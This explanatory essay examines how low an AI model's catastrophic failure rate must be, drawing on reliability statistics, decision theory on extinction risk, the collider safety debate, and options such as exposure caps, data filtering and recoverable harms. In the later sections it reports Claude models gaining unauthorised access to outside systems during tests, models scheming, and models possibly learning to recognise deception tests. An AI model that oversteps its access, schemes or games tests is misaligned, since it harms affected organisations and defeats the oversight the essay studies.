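Suppose an AI developer is 98% sure that a model has no relevant fault, and the model handles a billion queries in a pilot release without a failure. The developer can then allow five billion more with 99% confidence that none will fail. If none do, the total is six billion and the next stage can be 30 billion. After four such stages, the total exceeds a trillion queries.

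But risk accumulates across stages, so a developer can have 99% confidence at every stage and still face a lifetime risk above 1%. This developer's total risk could be as high as 2%, the initial chance of a fault. A developer who was only 53% sure the model had no fault could also promise 99% confidence at every stage, by expanding total use 4% at a time. After about 180 stages the model would reach a trillion queries, and the total risk could have been as high as 47%. Staged release can still limit the damage. If the developer notices the first failure and stops, a flaw that might have caused thousands of catastrophes causes one. When smaller failures come first, the developer may find the flaw before any catastrophe occurs.

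The speed of growth also matters. If a factory adds vehicles to a fleet at a constant rate and the multiple is five, one safe year justifies only about another year and a half, because the fleet is larger by then. An AI company can expand much faster than a car factory. At a trillion queries a year, users would make the first stage's five billion queries in less than two days, leaving hardly any time to notice that something has gone wrong.

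Bishop and colleagues think the initial belief could be justified for a simple vehicle in a controlled place, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. They don't expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a self-driving car for public roads is free of faults, because it relies on machine learning and meets situations too complex for simple safety monitors. This problem is at least as serious for a language model. For self-driving cars, they suggest starting from a belief that the accident rate is very low. In their example, 80% confidence in a rate of 10^-8 per kilometre supports careful expansion for about the first million kilometres. After that, even a rate of 10^-8 adds noticeably to the risk, and the developer needs new evidence.

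The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, which is as unrealistic for AI models as it is in testing. Past experience can still provide some evidence if there is reason to think the new conditions are no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to an area with fewer difficult situations. With 200 safe trials in the new area, confidence that the vehicle meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 safe trials from the old area raises it to 89.9%, and more old-area trials would add very little.

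Developers need detailed records too. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the records show only that it failed, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. An AI company that logged needless refusals and missed dangers under one heading would run the same risk.

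### The chance that the argument is wrong

Doubt about a method can outweigh the estimate it gives, and the same is true of any argument for a tiny probability. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined what follows from this, using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. The theory, the model of the problem or the arithmetic could be wrong. The full probability is

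P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that a model's lifetime failure probability is 1%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of a catastrophe is 50%. The total probability of a catastrophe is then about 3.5%. If the developer replaces the argument with one for 10^-20 per query that is just as likely to be flawed, the total is still 2.5%. Arguing for an even lower failure probability would barely reduce this total, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

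*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) makes the same point about certified systems. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but it could fail as often as once in a thousand if they are wrong. The lowest chance of failure they can then claim for the next use is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the certified figure. The numbers are invented, but the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant show that careful safety claims are sometimes badly wrong.

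Safe operation gradually reduces this doubt. With 80% confidence in a failure rate of 10^-5, about 1,000 safe uses bring the worst-case risk on the next use down to 10^-4. But that figure is of little help for a trillion queries, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues warn against using such figures to predict a long run of future uses.

A flawed safety argument doesn't make a disaster likely, since a model may be safe for reasons its developer failed to identify. A second argument can also help if it would hold even when the first failed. For example, a developer might combine evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to design a virus with evidence that laboratories would refuse to make one. But if both arguments depend on the assumption that only trained biologists would try, a single mistake about who the attackers are could undermine both.

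## Can any failure rate be acceptable when the harm is extinction?

Some failure rate can be acceptable even when the harm is extinction. Every course of action, including building no AI, leaves some chance of extinction, so a rule that allowed no chance would forbid all of them. But the arguments for zero tolerance give good reasons to set the budget B far below 0.01 and to count the risk over more than one model's lifetime.

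People who reject every positive failure rate usually rely on one of three claims. The first is that extinction is infinitely bad, or outranks every possible benefit, so the budget B has to be zero. The second is that nobody may impose such a risk on others without their consent, so B has to be zero unless all eight billion people agree. The third is that nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it. In that case, a small B may be tolerable once, but not if developers keep renewing it.

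### When the loss is infinite

The expected loss over a deployment is the number of queries times the failure rate per query times the size of the loss. If extinction is an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite for any failure rate above zero. A rate of 10^-40 per query is then as bad as a rate of 10^-14.

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it makes the expected loss infinite, whether or not a developer releases a model. A developer who withholds a model still leaves humanity facing pandemics, nuclear war and other companies' models. There are natural risks too. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2002) cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across, which might well end the human species, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Comparing expected losses therefore can't help anyone decide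 whether to release the model.

One possible solution is to compare each option's probability of extinction. Philosophers say one consideration has lexical priority over another if no amount of the second can outweigh the first, much as we alphabetize words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. A decision-maker who gave extinction lexical priority would choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction and consider other benefits only to break a tie.

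Under this rule, B equals the extinction risk that the model removes elsewhere, so it can be above zero. If a model's help with deflecting asteroids lowered the chance of extinction by 10^-9, the model could add up to 10^-9 of its own, or 10^-21 per query over a trillion queries. But a model that cured every cancer and added an extinction risk of 10^-30 would be unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this approach "implausibly fanatical" because it requires people to minimise one probability no matter what else is lost.

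Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, imagines a donor who believes that a great work of art outranks any amount of ordinary welfare. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training, so the donor should give everything to art schools and nothing to the poor. A government that gave the same priority to preventing extinction would have to spend every spare dollar on reducing the risk, however small the reduction.

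### Ignoring very small probabilities

In this debate, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny probability of an outcome should decide a choice if the stakes are large enough. Many philosophers find this absurd, and some propose ignoring probabilities below a threshold.

If a developer ignores risks below a threshold, the result depends on how an assessor describes the danger. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion, and a model has a 10^-8 chance of causing extinction through an engineered pandemic. The developer counts this risk if it lists "pandemic" as one danger, but ignores all of it if it lists a hundred equally likely pathogens separately, because each has a probability of 10^-10. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously compromises rational choice. Someone who ignores many small risks can also end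 up accepting a very large total risk.

The other common proposal is to cap the loss assigned to any outcome. Each additional death then adds less to the loss as the total approaches the cap. Suppose the loss from n deaths is 1 − e^(−n/1,000,000,000), which never exceeds 1. The certain death of four billion people has a loss of 0.982. A 98% chance that all eight billion die has an expected loss of 0.980, so the formula ranks near-certain extinction as slightly better than losing half of humanity. A different formula could avoid this result, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that any bounded scale leads to extreme risk-seeking near its lower limit.

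There is also a serious argument for fanaticism. Suppose one option is certain to benefit one person, picked at random from n people, and another has a 1/n chance of giving all n a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would get more under the second option, so everyone should prefer it. Because n can be as large as we like, this means giving up a certain good for a minuscule chance of an enormous one.

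The same reasoning applies to harm. If one person chosen at random from eight billion is certain to die, each person's risk of death is one in eight billion. A one in eight billion (1.25 × 10^-10) chance of extinction puts each person at the same risk. Anyone who judges the two options only by the risk to each living person should therefore consider them equally bad.

The main argument against fanaticism involves gambles whose payoffs have no upper limit. One such gamble has a one-half chance of paying 2, a one-quarter chance of paying 4, and so on without end. Its expected payoff is infinite, so a fanatic would prefer the gamble to any prize it could pay. After learning the result, the fanatic would pay to exchange the prize for a new gamble, and might pay beforehand not to learn the result.

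These problems are most severe when the stakes have no limit. A budget that counts only people now alive has a worst case of eight billion deaths, so it doesn't need a theory of infinite stakes. B becomes much harder to set once a regulator also counts everyone who might live later.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived an infinite expected loss without assuming that any particular disaster was infinitely bad. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, starts from the fact that there is too little data to know exactly how likely extreme disasters are.

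Suppose changes in a society's consumption follow a bell curve, but economists have to estimate the curve's width from past data. Allowing for error in that estimate gives a curve with fatter tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely. The probability of a disaster still falls as its scale increases, but only as a power of the scale, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors rises exponentially because they have so little. Beyond some scale, the value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. More data raises the scale at which this happens, but the expected value remains infinite.

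Weitzman avoided an infinite result by setting a floor below which consumption can't fall. The floor depends on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. As that amount rises without limit, the floor approaches zero and the result again grows without limit.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) uses a simpler version to show that fat tails alone don't produce an infinite loss. Let c be consumption as a fraction of today's level. Near zero, the probability density is proportional to c^k and the loss of well-being is proportional to c^(1−α). A smaller k means a fatter tail, and a larger α means stronger aversion to risk. Multiplying the density by the loss and adding up from a consumption floor to today's level gives the expected loss. The table shows the expected loss in arbitrary units for two pairs of k and α that Nordhaus considers.

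| Floor on consumption | Expected loss if k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 | Expected loss if k = 1 and α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's level | 0.99 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 198 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 1,998 |

The worst disasters hardly affect the total in the middle column, but they determine the total in the last column, where lowering the floor always increases it.

Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^-1,000,000. He thinks it is more realistic to assume that societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive. He adds that the theorem does not compare policies. For example, if no policy can stop the largest asteroids, they have no bearing on which policy to choose, however terrible they are.

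These are good reasons to reject an infinite loss, but they don't resolve Weitzman's main concern. Any limit on the loss replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the limit, and people may have little basis for choosing that limit. A failure budget for extinction has the same weakness. If a regulator tolerates 100 expected deaths and counts only the eight billion people now alive, B is 1.25 × 10^-8. Kent roughly estimates that extinction would also prevent 10^17 future lives, if ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. Counting those lives lowers B to 10^-15.

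### Allowed risks that add up to a forbidden one

Some moral theories forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. For example, a person might hold that killing an innocent human being is always wrong. Such a theory also needs a rule for acts that only might kill someone. Huemer describes three possibilities:

- Forbid any act with a chance of killing an innocent person. Almost every act has some such chance, including driving a friend to the airport.
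- Forbid the act only when the death is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
- Forbid the act when the probability exceeds a threshold.

The threshold seems the most reasonable, but Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that it leads to a paradox. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The theory permits shooting a murderer but not someone unaware of the danger, and the marksman can't be sure which each skier is.

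Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. The theory permits shooting either skier, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96^2, or 7.8%. It would also forbid firing a single bullet that would hit both, even though two separate bullets would kill the same people.

The same paradox arises for an AI model. Suppose a regulator permits any query whose chance of causing extinction is at most 10^-12, and every query is exactly at that limit. Over a trillion queries, N × p is 1 and the chance of extinction is 63%. The rule permits every query, even though the deployment as a whole is monstrous. Releasing the model is also like firing the single bullet, because the developer takes on the whole 63% risk in one decision.

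In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold by basing the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. In the skiers' case, neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so the marksman may shoot both. This is plausible when the risks fall on different people. It also explains why a country may run criminal courts even though they will certainly convict some innocent people, as long as each innocent person's risk is low.

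It doesn't help with extinction, because every query threatens the same eight billion people, and each of them faces a 63% chance of death over the deployment. Huemer points out that the paradox returns whenever separate acts put the same person at risk. That may be unusual in the courts, but it is always true of extinction risks.

Huemer also shows that limiting each person's risk can permit terrible harm. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. One has a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent man. The other destroys one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids the first and allows the second, because no resident of the ten cities faces more than a 10% chance of death. For the same reason, a limit of one in a million per person would allow an AI model that was certain to kill 8,000 people chosen at random from the world's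 population.

Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach suggest a different solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They keep ordinary expected values but put a ceiling on the total value of lesser goods. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units and killing an innocent person costs 1,000, then no number of lives saved can justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. Applied to extinction, this gives

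B ≤ greatest possible benefit ÷ loss from extinction

A failure budget of 0.01 requires extinction to be 100 times as bad as the greatest possible benefit is good. The cap on benefits applies to their total, so dividing a deployment into a trillion queries can't increase the permitted risk. But somebody has to choose the ratio, and capping benefits means that saving one more life counts for almost nothing when many others have already been saved.

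### Does a lifetime budget solve the problem?

A lifetime budget avoids the 63% result because it limits the chance of failure across the whole series of queries. Huemer considers a similar rule for individuals and thinks it fails. Suppose courts could convict only if the chance of innocence was below one in 100,000. After a million convictions, at least one innocent person would almost certainly be in prison. A limit on the total chance of convicting anyone wrongly would therefore force later juries to demand ever stronger proof. If the limit applied to each juror separately, two jurors at the same trial might need different standards of proof because one had served before.

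This objection is weaker for extinction. Each wrongful conviction harms a different person, and freeing a culprit because other juries had used up the permitted risk would be unfair to the victim. The risk of extinction falls on the same people every time. If a developer can't release a model because earlier models have used up the budget, the developer loses a business opportunity and everyone else avoids an additional risk of death.

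The total risk still depends on the lifetime each budget covers. A hundred successive versions, each with a budget of 0.01, would again allow a 63% chance of extinction. A single budget for all versions and all companies prevents this, but the regulator must decide how many years it covers. When a ten-year budget expires, its replacement allows another ten years of risk.

### Imposing the risk without consent

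The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's alternative to giving everyone a veto. He thinks that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". For instance, drivers endanger each other, but most people benefit from being able to drive.

Contractualists hold that moral rules must be ones no individual could reasonably reject, but they disagree about when to apply this test. Some ask whether a person could reject the risk beforehand, when the chance of harm is small, while others ask whether the eventual victims could reject it afterwards. The second group worries about a few people dying so that many others can have a minor convenience.

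If each person must be able to accept a failure budget beforehand, the budget has to be much stricter for extinction than for smaller disasters. A failure that kills ten million people at random gives each person a 1 in 800 chance of dying, so a budget of 0.01 means an individual risk of 1 in 80,000. If the failure kills everyone, the same budget gives each person a 1% risk. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death in return for the benefits of AI could agree to an extinction budget of at most 10^-6. People who get no benefit could reasonably reject even that, and nobody can ask future generations whether they accept it.

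### When nobody can learn from the first failure

After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and engineers change the design, but after extinction no one would be left to do either. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that this calls for a different kind of decision-making. They compare humanity to a gambler who can recover from any loss except losing everything, which they call ruin. They would forbid any action that might cause global ruin unless its supporters could show with near-certainty that it was safe.

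Their main argument is that risks accumulate. A one in 10,000 chance of ruin may look reasonable, but whoever accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 repetitions the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 46,000 it is 99%. If the yearly risk is a constant r, the chance of surviving T years is

(1 − r)^T

which approaches zero as T grows, however small r is. The table shows how long this takes.

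| Constant yearly risk | Ruin within 100 years | Within a million years | Within a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10^-6 | 0.01% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10^-8 | 0.0001% | 1% | 99.995% |
| 10^-11 | 0.0000001% | 0.001% | 1% |

Humanity can have a good chance of surviving forever despite a continuing risk of extinction, if that risk falls quickly enough. In that case, it doesn't follow that people should treat any real risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable, which is what Taleb and colleagues conclude. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% in the first decade and halves in each decade after that. The risks add up to 2%, so humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving them all, even over unlimited time. In general, the chance of surviving forever stays above zero if the yearly risks have a finite sum and none of them is 100%.

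Extinction can be eventually certain even if the annual risk keeps falling. If the risk is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, so extinction is certain given unlimited time. But the chance of extinction would take about 10^30 years to reach 50%, far longer than the Earth will last. The risk over any period that matters can therefore be negligible even when eventual extinction is certain. If a model has no fault that could cause extinction, repeated use adds no extinction risk.

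Because extinction is final, there is reason to limit the total risk from all models, but not to set every model's failure budget at zero. A regulator could allow the first model a 0.005 probability of causing extinction over its lifetime, allow the second 0.0025, and keep halving the allowance so that the total never exceeded 0.01. If every model answered a trillion queries, the tenth would need a failure rate of about 10^-17 per query. Developers would have to keep making models safer or stop releasing them.

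Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle only where harm can spread globally and irreversibly. Critics say the principle leads to paralysis, since even crossing the road is risky, but Taleb and colleagues answer that a road accident can't spread to all of humanity. They would apply the principle to genetically modified crops, but not to vaccines or small amounts of nuclear power, whose risks they would weigh against the benefits.

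This answers the objection about crossing the road, but not the objection that refusing a technology may also lead to ruin. Taleb and colleagues generally prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new technology as a remedy, because remedies have side effects. They reject the argument that genetically modified crops could prevent famine, comparing it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison assumes that a safer way out exists. Taleb and colleagues say it does, because better farming and economic policies could reduce hunger. But if AI were the only practical way to stop a deadly pandemic, avoiding AI would not obviously be the cautious choice.

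They also apply the idea of infinite harm inconsistently. They argue that any non-zero probability of infinite harm outweighs every finite benefit, but elsewhere call an increase in the probability of ruin from 10^-40 to 10^-30 "not quite worrisome". If the harm were infinite, even 10^-40 would be intolerable. In practice they accept that some probabilities are small enough to disregard, so they still have to set a threshold.

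### The argument over a particle collider

Physicists faced that question around 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would absorb ordinary matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this was impossible. Two groups also calculated upper limits on the risk from evidence in space, where similar collisions occur naturally. One relied mainly on the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years, and the other on the rate at which stars explode.

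The second group put the chance of a rapid destruction of the Earth below 2 × 10^-8 over the collider's ten-year life. They called this a "safe and stringent upper bound" and said the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the second claim was wrong, because 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk were at the upper bound, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one, and the chance of destroying the Earth would be 63%.

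The first group said that a limit of one in 5,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, that limit allowed 1.2 million expected deaths. After Kent criticised their paper, they tightened their calculations by a factor of ten, removed the reassuring descriptions and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They still said the theoretical arguments were convincing by themselves. By then the US government had authorised the experiment, and Kent understood that it had relied on the original paper.

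Kent objected mainly to how the physicists had interpreted their numbers. A limit of 2 × 10^-8 on the probability of killing all six billion people allows up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and people who dislike risk should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad. The leader of the panel assessing a similar experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But unless someone does that multiplication, a probability of 2 × 10^-8 sounds negligible however many people the event would kill.

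Kent compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which require a risk below about one in a million per year for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Holding expected deaths constant gives

10^-6 × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15 per year

as the corresponding limit for killing everyone. Kent wanted the risk to be far below even that, and suggested 10^-22 if future lives count as much as present ones. For an AI model that answers a trillion queries in a year, these limits would be 10^-27 and 10^-34 per query. The first is ten million times stricter than the looser of Stuart Russell's limits for extinction.

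The collider's upper limits showed only that a higher risk would probably have left visible evidence in space. The actual risk could have been zero. Kent argued that anyone relying on such a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were equal to it. An AI company with a clean test record faces the same question. But the physicists could also appeal to well-tested theories of matter, while AI developers have no comparable theory of how their models behave.

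Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to assess its risk. Otherwise, scientists could calculate whatever upper bound on the risk the evidence allowed and then declare it acceptable.

### The case for accepting some risk

Kent acknowledged that his limits might be too strict because they left out the benefits. If extinction is a finite loss, a large enough benefit can justify a small enough risk. Huemer prefers finite weights because they allow the risks of separate acts to be added together. If certain extinction has weight W, a probability p of extinction has weight p × W. A trillion acceptable queries therefore can't add up to an unacceptable deployment, provided the benefits add up too.

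Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives through better medicine. If extinction would kill eight billion people and nothing else mattered, the benefit and the risk would balance at

B = 100,000 ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 × 10^-5

or 1.25 × 10^-17 per query over a trillion queries. Withholding a model with a lower risk than that would cost more lives, on average, than releasing it. Charles Jones's calculations, which give great weight to economic growth, support much larger risks. Counting Kent's 10^17 future lives would reduce the break-even budget to 10^-12, unless the model also improved those lives or made them more likely.

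Some people would accept an artificial extinction risk if it was smaller than the natural ones. Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a version of this called the "asteroid test", which sets the limit at about 10^-9 per year. Kent found it unconvincing, because the existence of unavoidable dangers doesn't entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. Similarly, an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend itself by pointing out that almost everyone alive today will die within 120 years.

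A benefit also counts only if getting it requires taking the risk. If a company could get the same medical advances from a specialised model with no knowledge of how to make viruses, those advances would not justify the extra risk of a general one. Likewise, if waiting a year would halve an extinction risk of 10^-5, it would prevent 40,000 expected deaths, so waiting would be worthwhile unless the delay itself caused more than 40,000 deaths.

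## What can a developer or regulator do when the required rate cannot be shown?

A developer who can't show a rate of 10^-14 per query can still calculate how much use the evidence supports. After n trials without a catastrophic failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/n. Dividing the budget by that rate gives the number of queries it permits:

N = B ÷ (3/n) = B × n/3

With a budget of 0.01, a million trials without a failure are enough to justify about 3,300 queries. A service that handles a trillion queries a year would reach that limit in a tenth of a second.

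| Clean trials | Cost at $0.001 each | Queries permitted at B = 0.01 | Time to use them at a trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | 3,300 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 billion | $1 million | 3.3 million | 105 seconds |
| 1 trillion | $1 billion | 3.3 billion | 29 hours |

Clean trials alone can therefore justify a narrow release but not a general one. Each permitted query requires 300 clean trials, which adds 30 cents to its cost. Few people would pay that for an everyday query, but a drug company might pay it for help with a protein. After a billion clean trials, 600 researchers could each send 20 queries every working day for a year. With a failure budget of 10^-4, the same trials would permit only 33,000 queries, each with $30 of testing.

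A narrow release also makes the trials more believable. Testers can imitate the questions of 600 known chemists more easily than those of a billion strangers, and fewer of the chemists are likely to be seeking a weapon.

### Capping exposure

A regulator could use this calculation to license a model for a fixed number of queries. The cap would limit the expected number of failures even if nobody understands why the model fails. Developers already have ways to restrict access, and Ziosi and colleagues mention gradual release, access for approved users only, and hosting a model on the developer's own servers.

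A cap on queries offers much less protection when one query is enough to cause catastrophic harm. An attacker may need only one answer, and a model that tried to escape its developer's control might need only one opportunity. The developer also has to keep the weights secret, since nobody can count the queries a stolen copy answers.

A limit on use has to include use inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how companies make those decisions. A limit on customers' queries would not cover a team of AI agents running experiments in the developer's own data centre.

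A cap on queries also cannot rise quickly, even with a clean record, because every 300 clean queries justify only one more and each extension needs its own share of the failure budget. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will find it hard to accept a cap of a few million queries.

### Withholding the model

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for halting work. MIRI is a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than humans. The engineer, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil and does not speak for all of MIRI, says that well-run refineries accept at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source. A company that can't reduce a much higher risk, even temporarily, may shut the plant. For the risk of human extinction from AI, the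 engineer uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and concludes that a mature industry would stop work at once.

The engineer acknowledges that the survey figure covers the whole field rather than one project in one year. But even if the true figure were a thousand times lower than 5%, it would still imply 400,000 expected deaths, compared with the refinery's limit of 0.0001 a year.

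The proposed halt applies to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and would last until researchers knew how to build it safely. The engineer guesses that an international ban would reduce the risk by a factor of ten to a hundred, and that heavy investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of ten. Starting from 5%, that leaves a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. Even the lower risk is about 17 times the essay's standard of three in a million, which it attributes to Arthur Compton, so a halt would not meet that standard either.

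One objection is that demanding an unprovable failure rate amounts to banning everything. The engineer replies that mature industries do not begin operations whose safety they can't guarantee at the required level of confidence. This is only partly true, since aviation regulators approve software without a measured failure rate, and NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on each mission, although astronauts volunteer for that risk. The engineer also admits that companies will try almost anything to avoid a shutdown, "often including motivated reasoning".

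Industries that go ahead without statistical proof usually rely on something else, such as simple backups, known physics or decades of accident records. The standard would still allow a chess program or a model licensed for a few million well-tested queries. It would stop a widely used general model that could credibly cause mass death and has no strong argument for its safety. That may be a serious loss if the model would also save many lives, but the regulator should then raise the budget openly, because a budget that lapses whenever proof is impossible doesn't limit anything.

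Withholding a model is harder to defend when only one company does it. Dario Amodei argues this in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin had criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if its own models are among the best.

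Developers who argue from marginal risk also say that withholding a model prevents little harm if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. These points support a rule that binds every company, but they don't show that any of the models is safe enough.

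### Removing the hazard

Safety engineers prefer to remove a danger before they try to guard against it, because guards can break and people can ignore warnings. The usual order, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions. For a language model, the nearest thing to an inherently safe design is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

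This makes evidence much easier to produce. Testing can't show that a model which knows how to make a pathogen will reveal it rarely enough, but a few thousand exam questions could give good evidence that a model doesn't know the subject. Measuring what a model can do under pressure is far easier than measuring how rarely it does something. Testers would have to make sure that the model was not hiding its knowledge, and to repeat the exam with a search engine and scientific papers available to it.

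Ziosi and colleagues cite experiments by O'Brien and by Lee as emerging evidence that filtering training data can leave models robustly lacking knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering. This is encouraging because designing a pathogen is complex, though filtering seems to work less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. But filters are expensive, make mistakes and must handle text in many languages. A paper on vaccines may also contain what an attacker needs. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) doubt that developers can remove all the dangerous material from such large datasets.

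The alternative is to train a model not to use what it knows. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, on training models to reason about safety rules before acting. The training reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. This is a substantial improvement, but going from 1% to 10^-14 would take twelve more tenfold reductions. The 1% and 10^-14 figures also measure different things, because tests for scheming deliberately create temptations that ordinary queries rarely contain.

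Machine unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model, has a similar weakness. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it suppresses harmful abilities in most situations, but attackers can easily bring them back with clever prompts or further training.

Removing knowledge of pathogens also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines. A developer could release a filtered model to everyone and keep an unfiltered one for a few hundred approved scientists, under an exposure cap. This would address the risk from pathogens but do little about an agent that attacks a power grid, because attacking computer systems takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing software.

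### Making the harm recoverable

If people can notice a failure and reverse its effects in time, it doesn't count against a budget for catastrophes. Suppose a bank delays each of an agent's large payments by a day, and staff catch 99.9% of the dangerous ones. The permitted rate of dangerous payments is then a thousand times as high as without the delay. The developer can also learn from the smaller failures that staff catch.

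Reliability engineers distinguish between evident failures, which operators notice during normal work, and hidden ones. MIRI's essay gives the example of a flat tyre, which a driver notices at once, and a flat spare, which may go unnoticed until the driver needs it. Safeguards are especially prone to hidden failure because they matter only in an emergency. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and discovering it changed the company's assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

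A series of security incidents at Anthropic shows both the value of recoverable failures and the difficulty of finding them. A configuration error connected supposedly simulated cybersecurity tests to the real internet, and in four cases Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic changed its practices within weeks of disclosing the first cases, but those changes would have come too late if one of the incidents had killed millions of people.

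Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August one of those revealed the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

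Even if all 481 million transcripts counted as clean trials for catastrophic failure, a developer could justify only 1.6 million queries at a budget of 0.01. Slow detection is the larger concern. Nobody at Anthropic knew of the January incident for about seven months, and a virus could spread around the world in less time than that.

Training can also hide failures that were previously evident. Developers who train a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to be honest, or they may teach it to recognise the tests. The second possibility terrifies the engineer in MIRI's essay, and it is a good reason to keep some tests out of training.

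### Arguing without a number

British safety law offers a way to proceed without proving a failure rate. Under ALARP, a company must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If an AI model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP as a way to deal with this problem.

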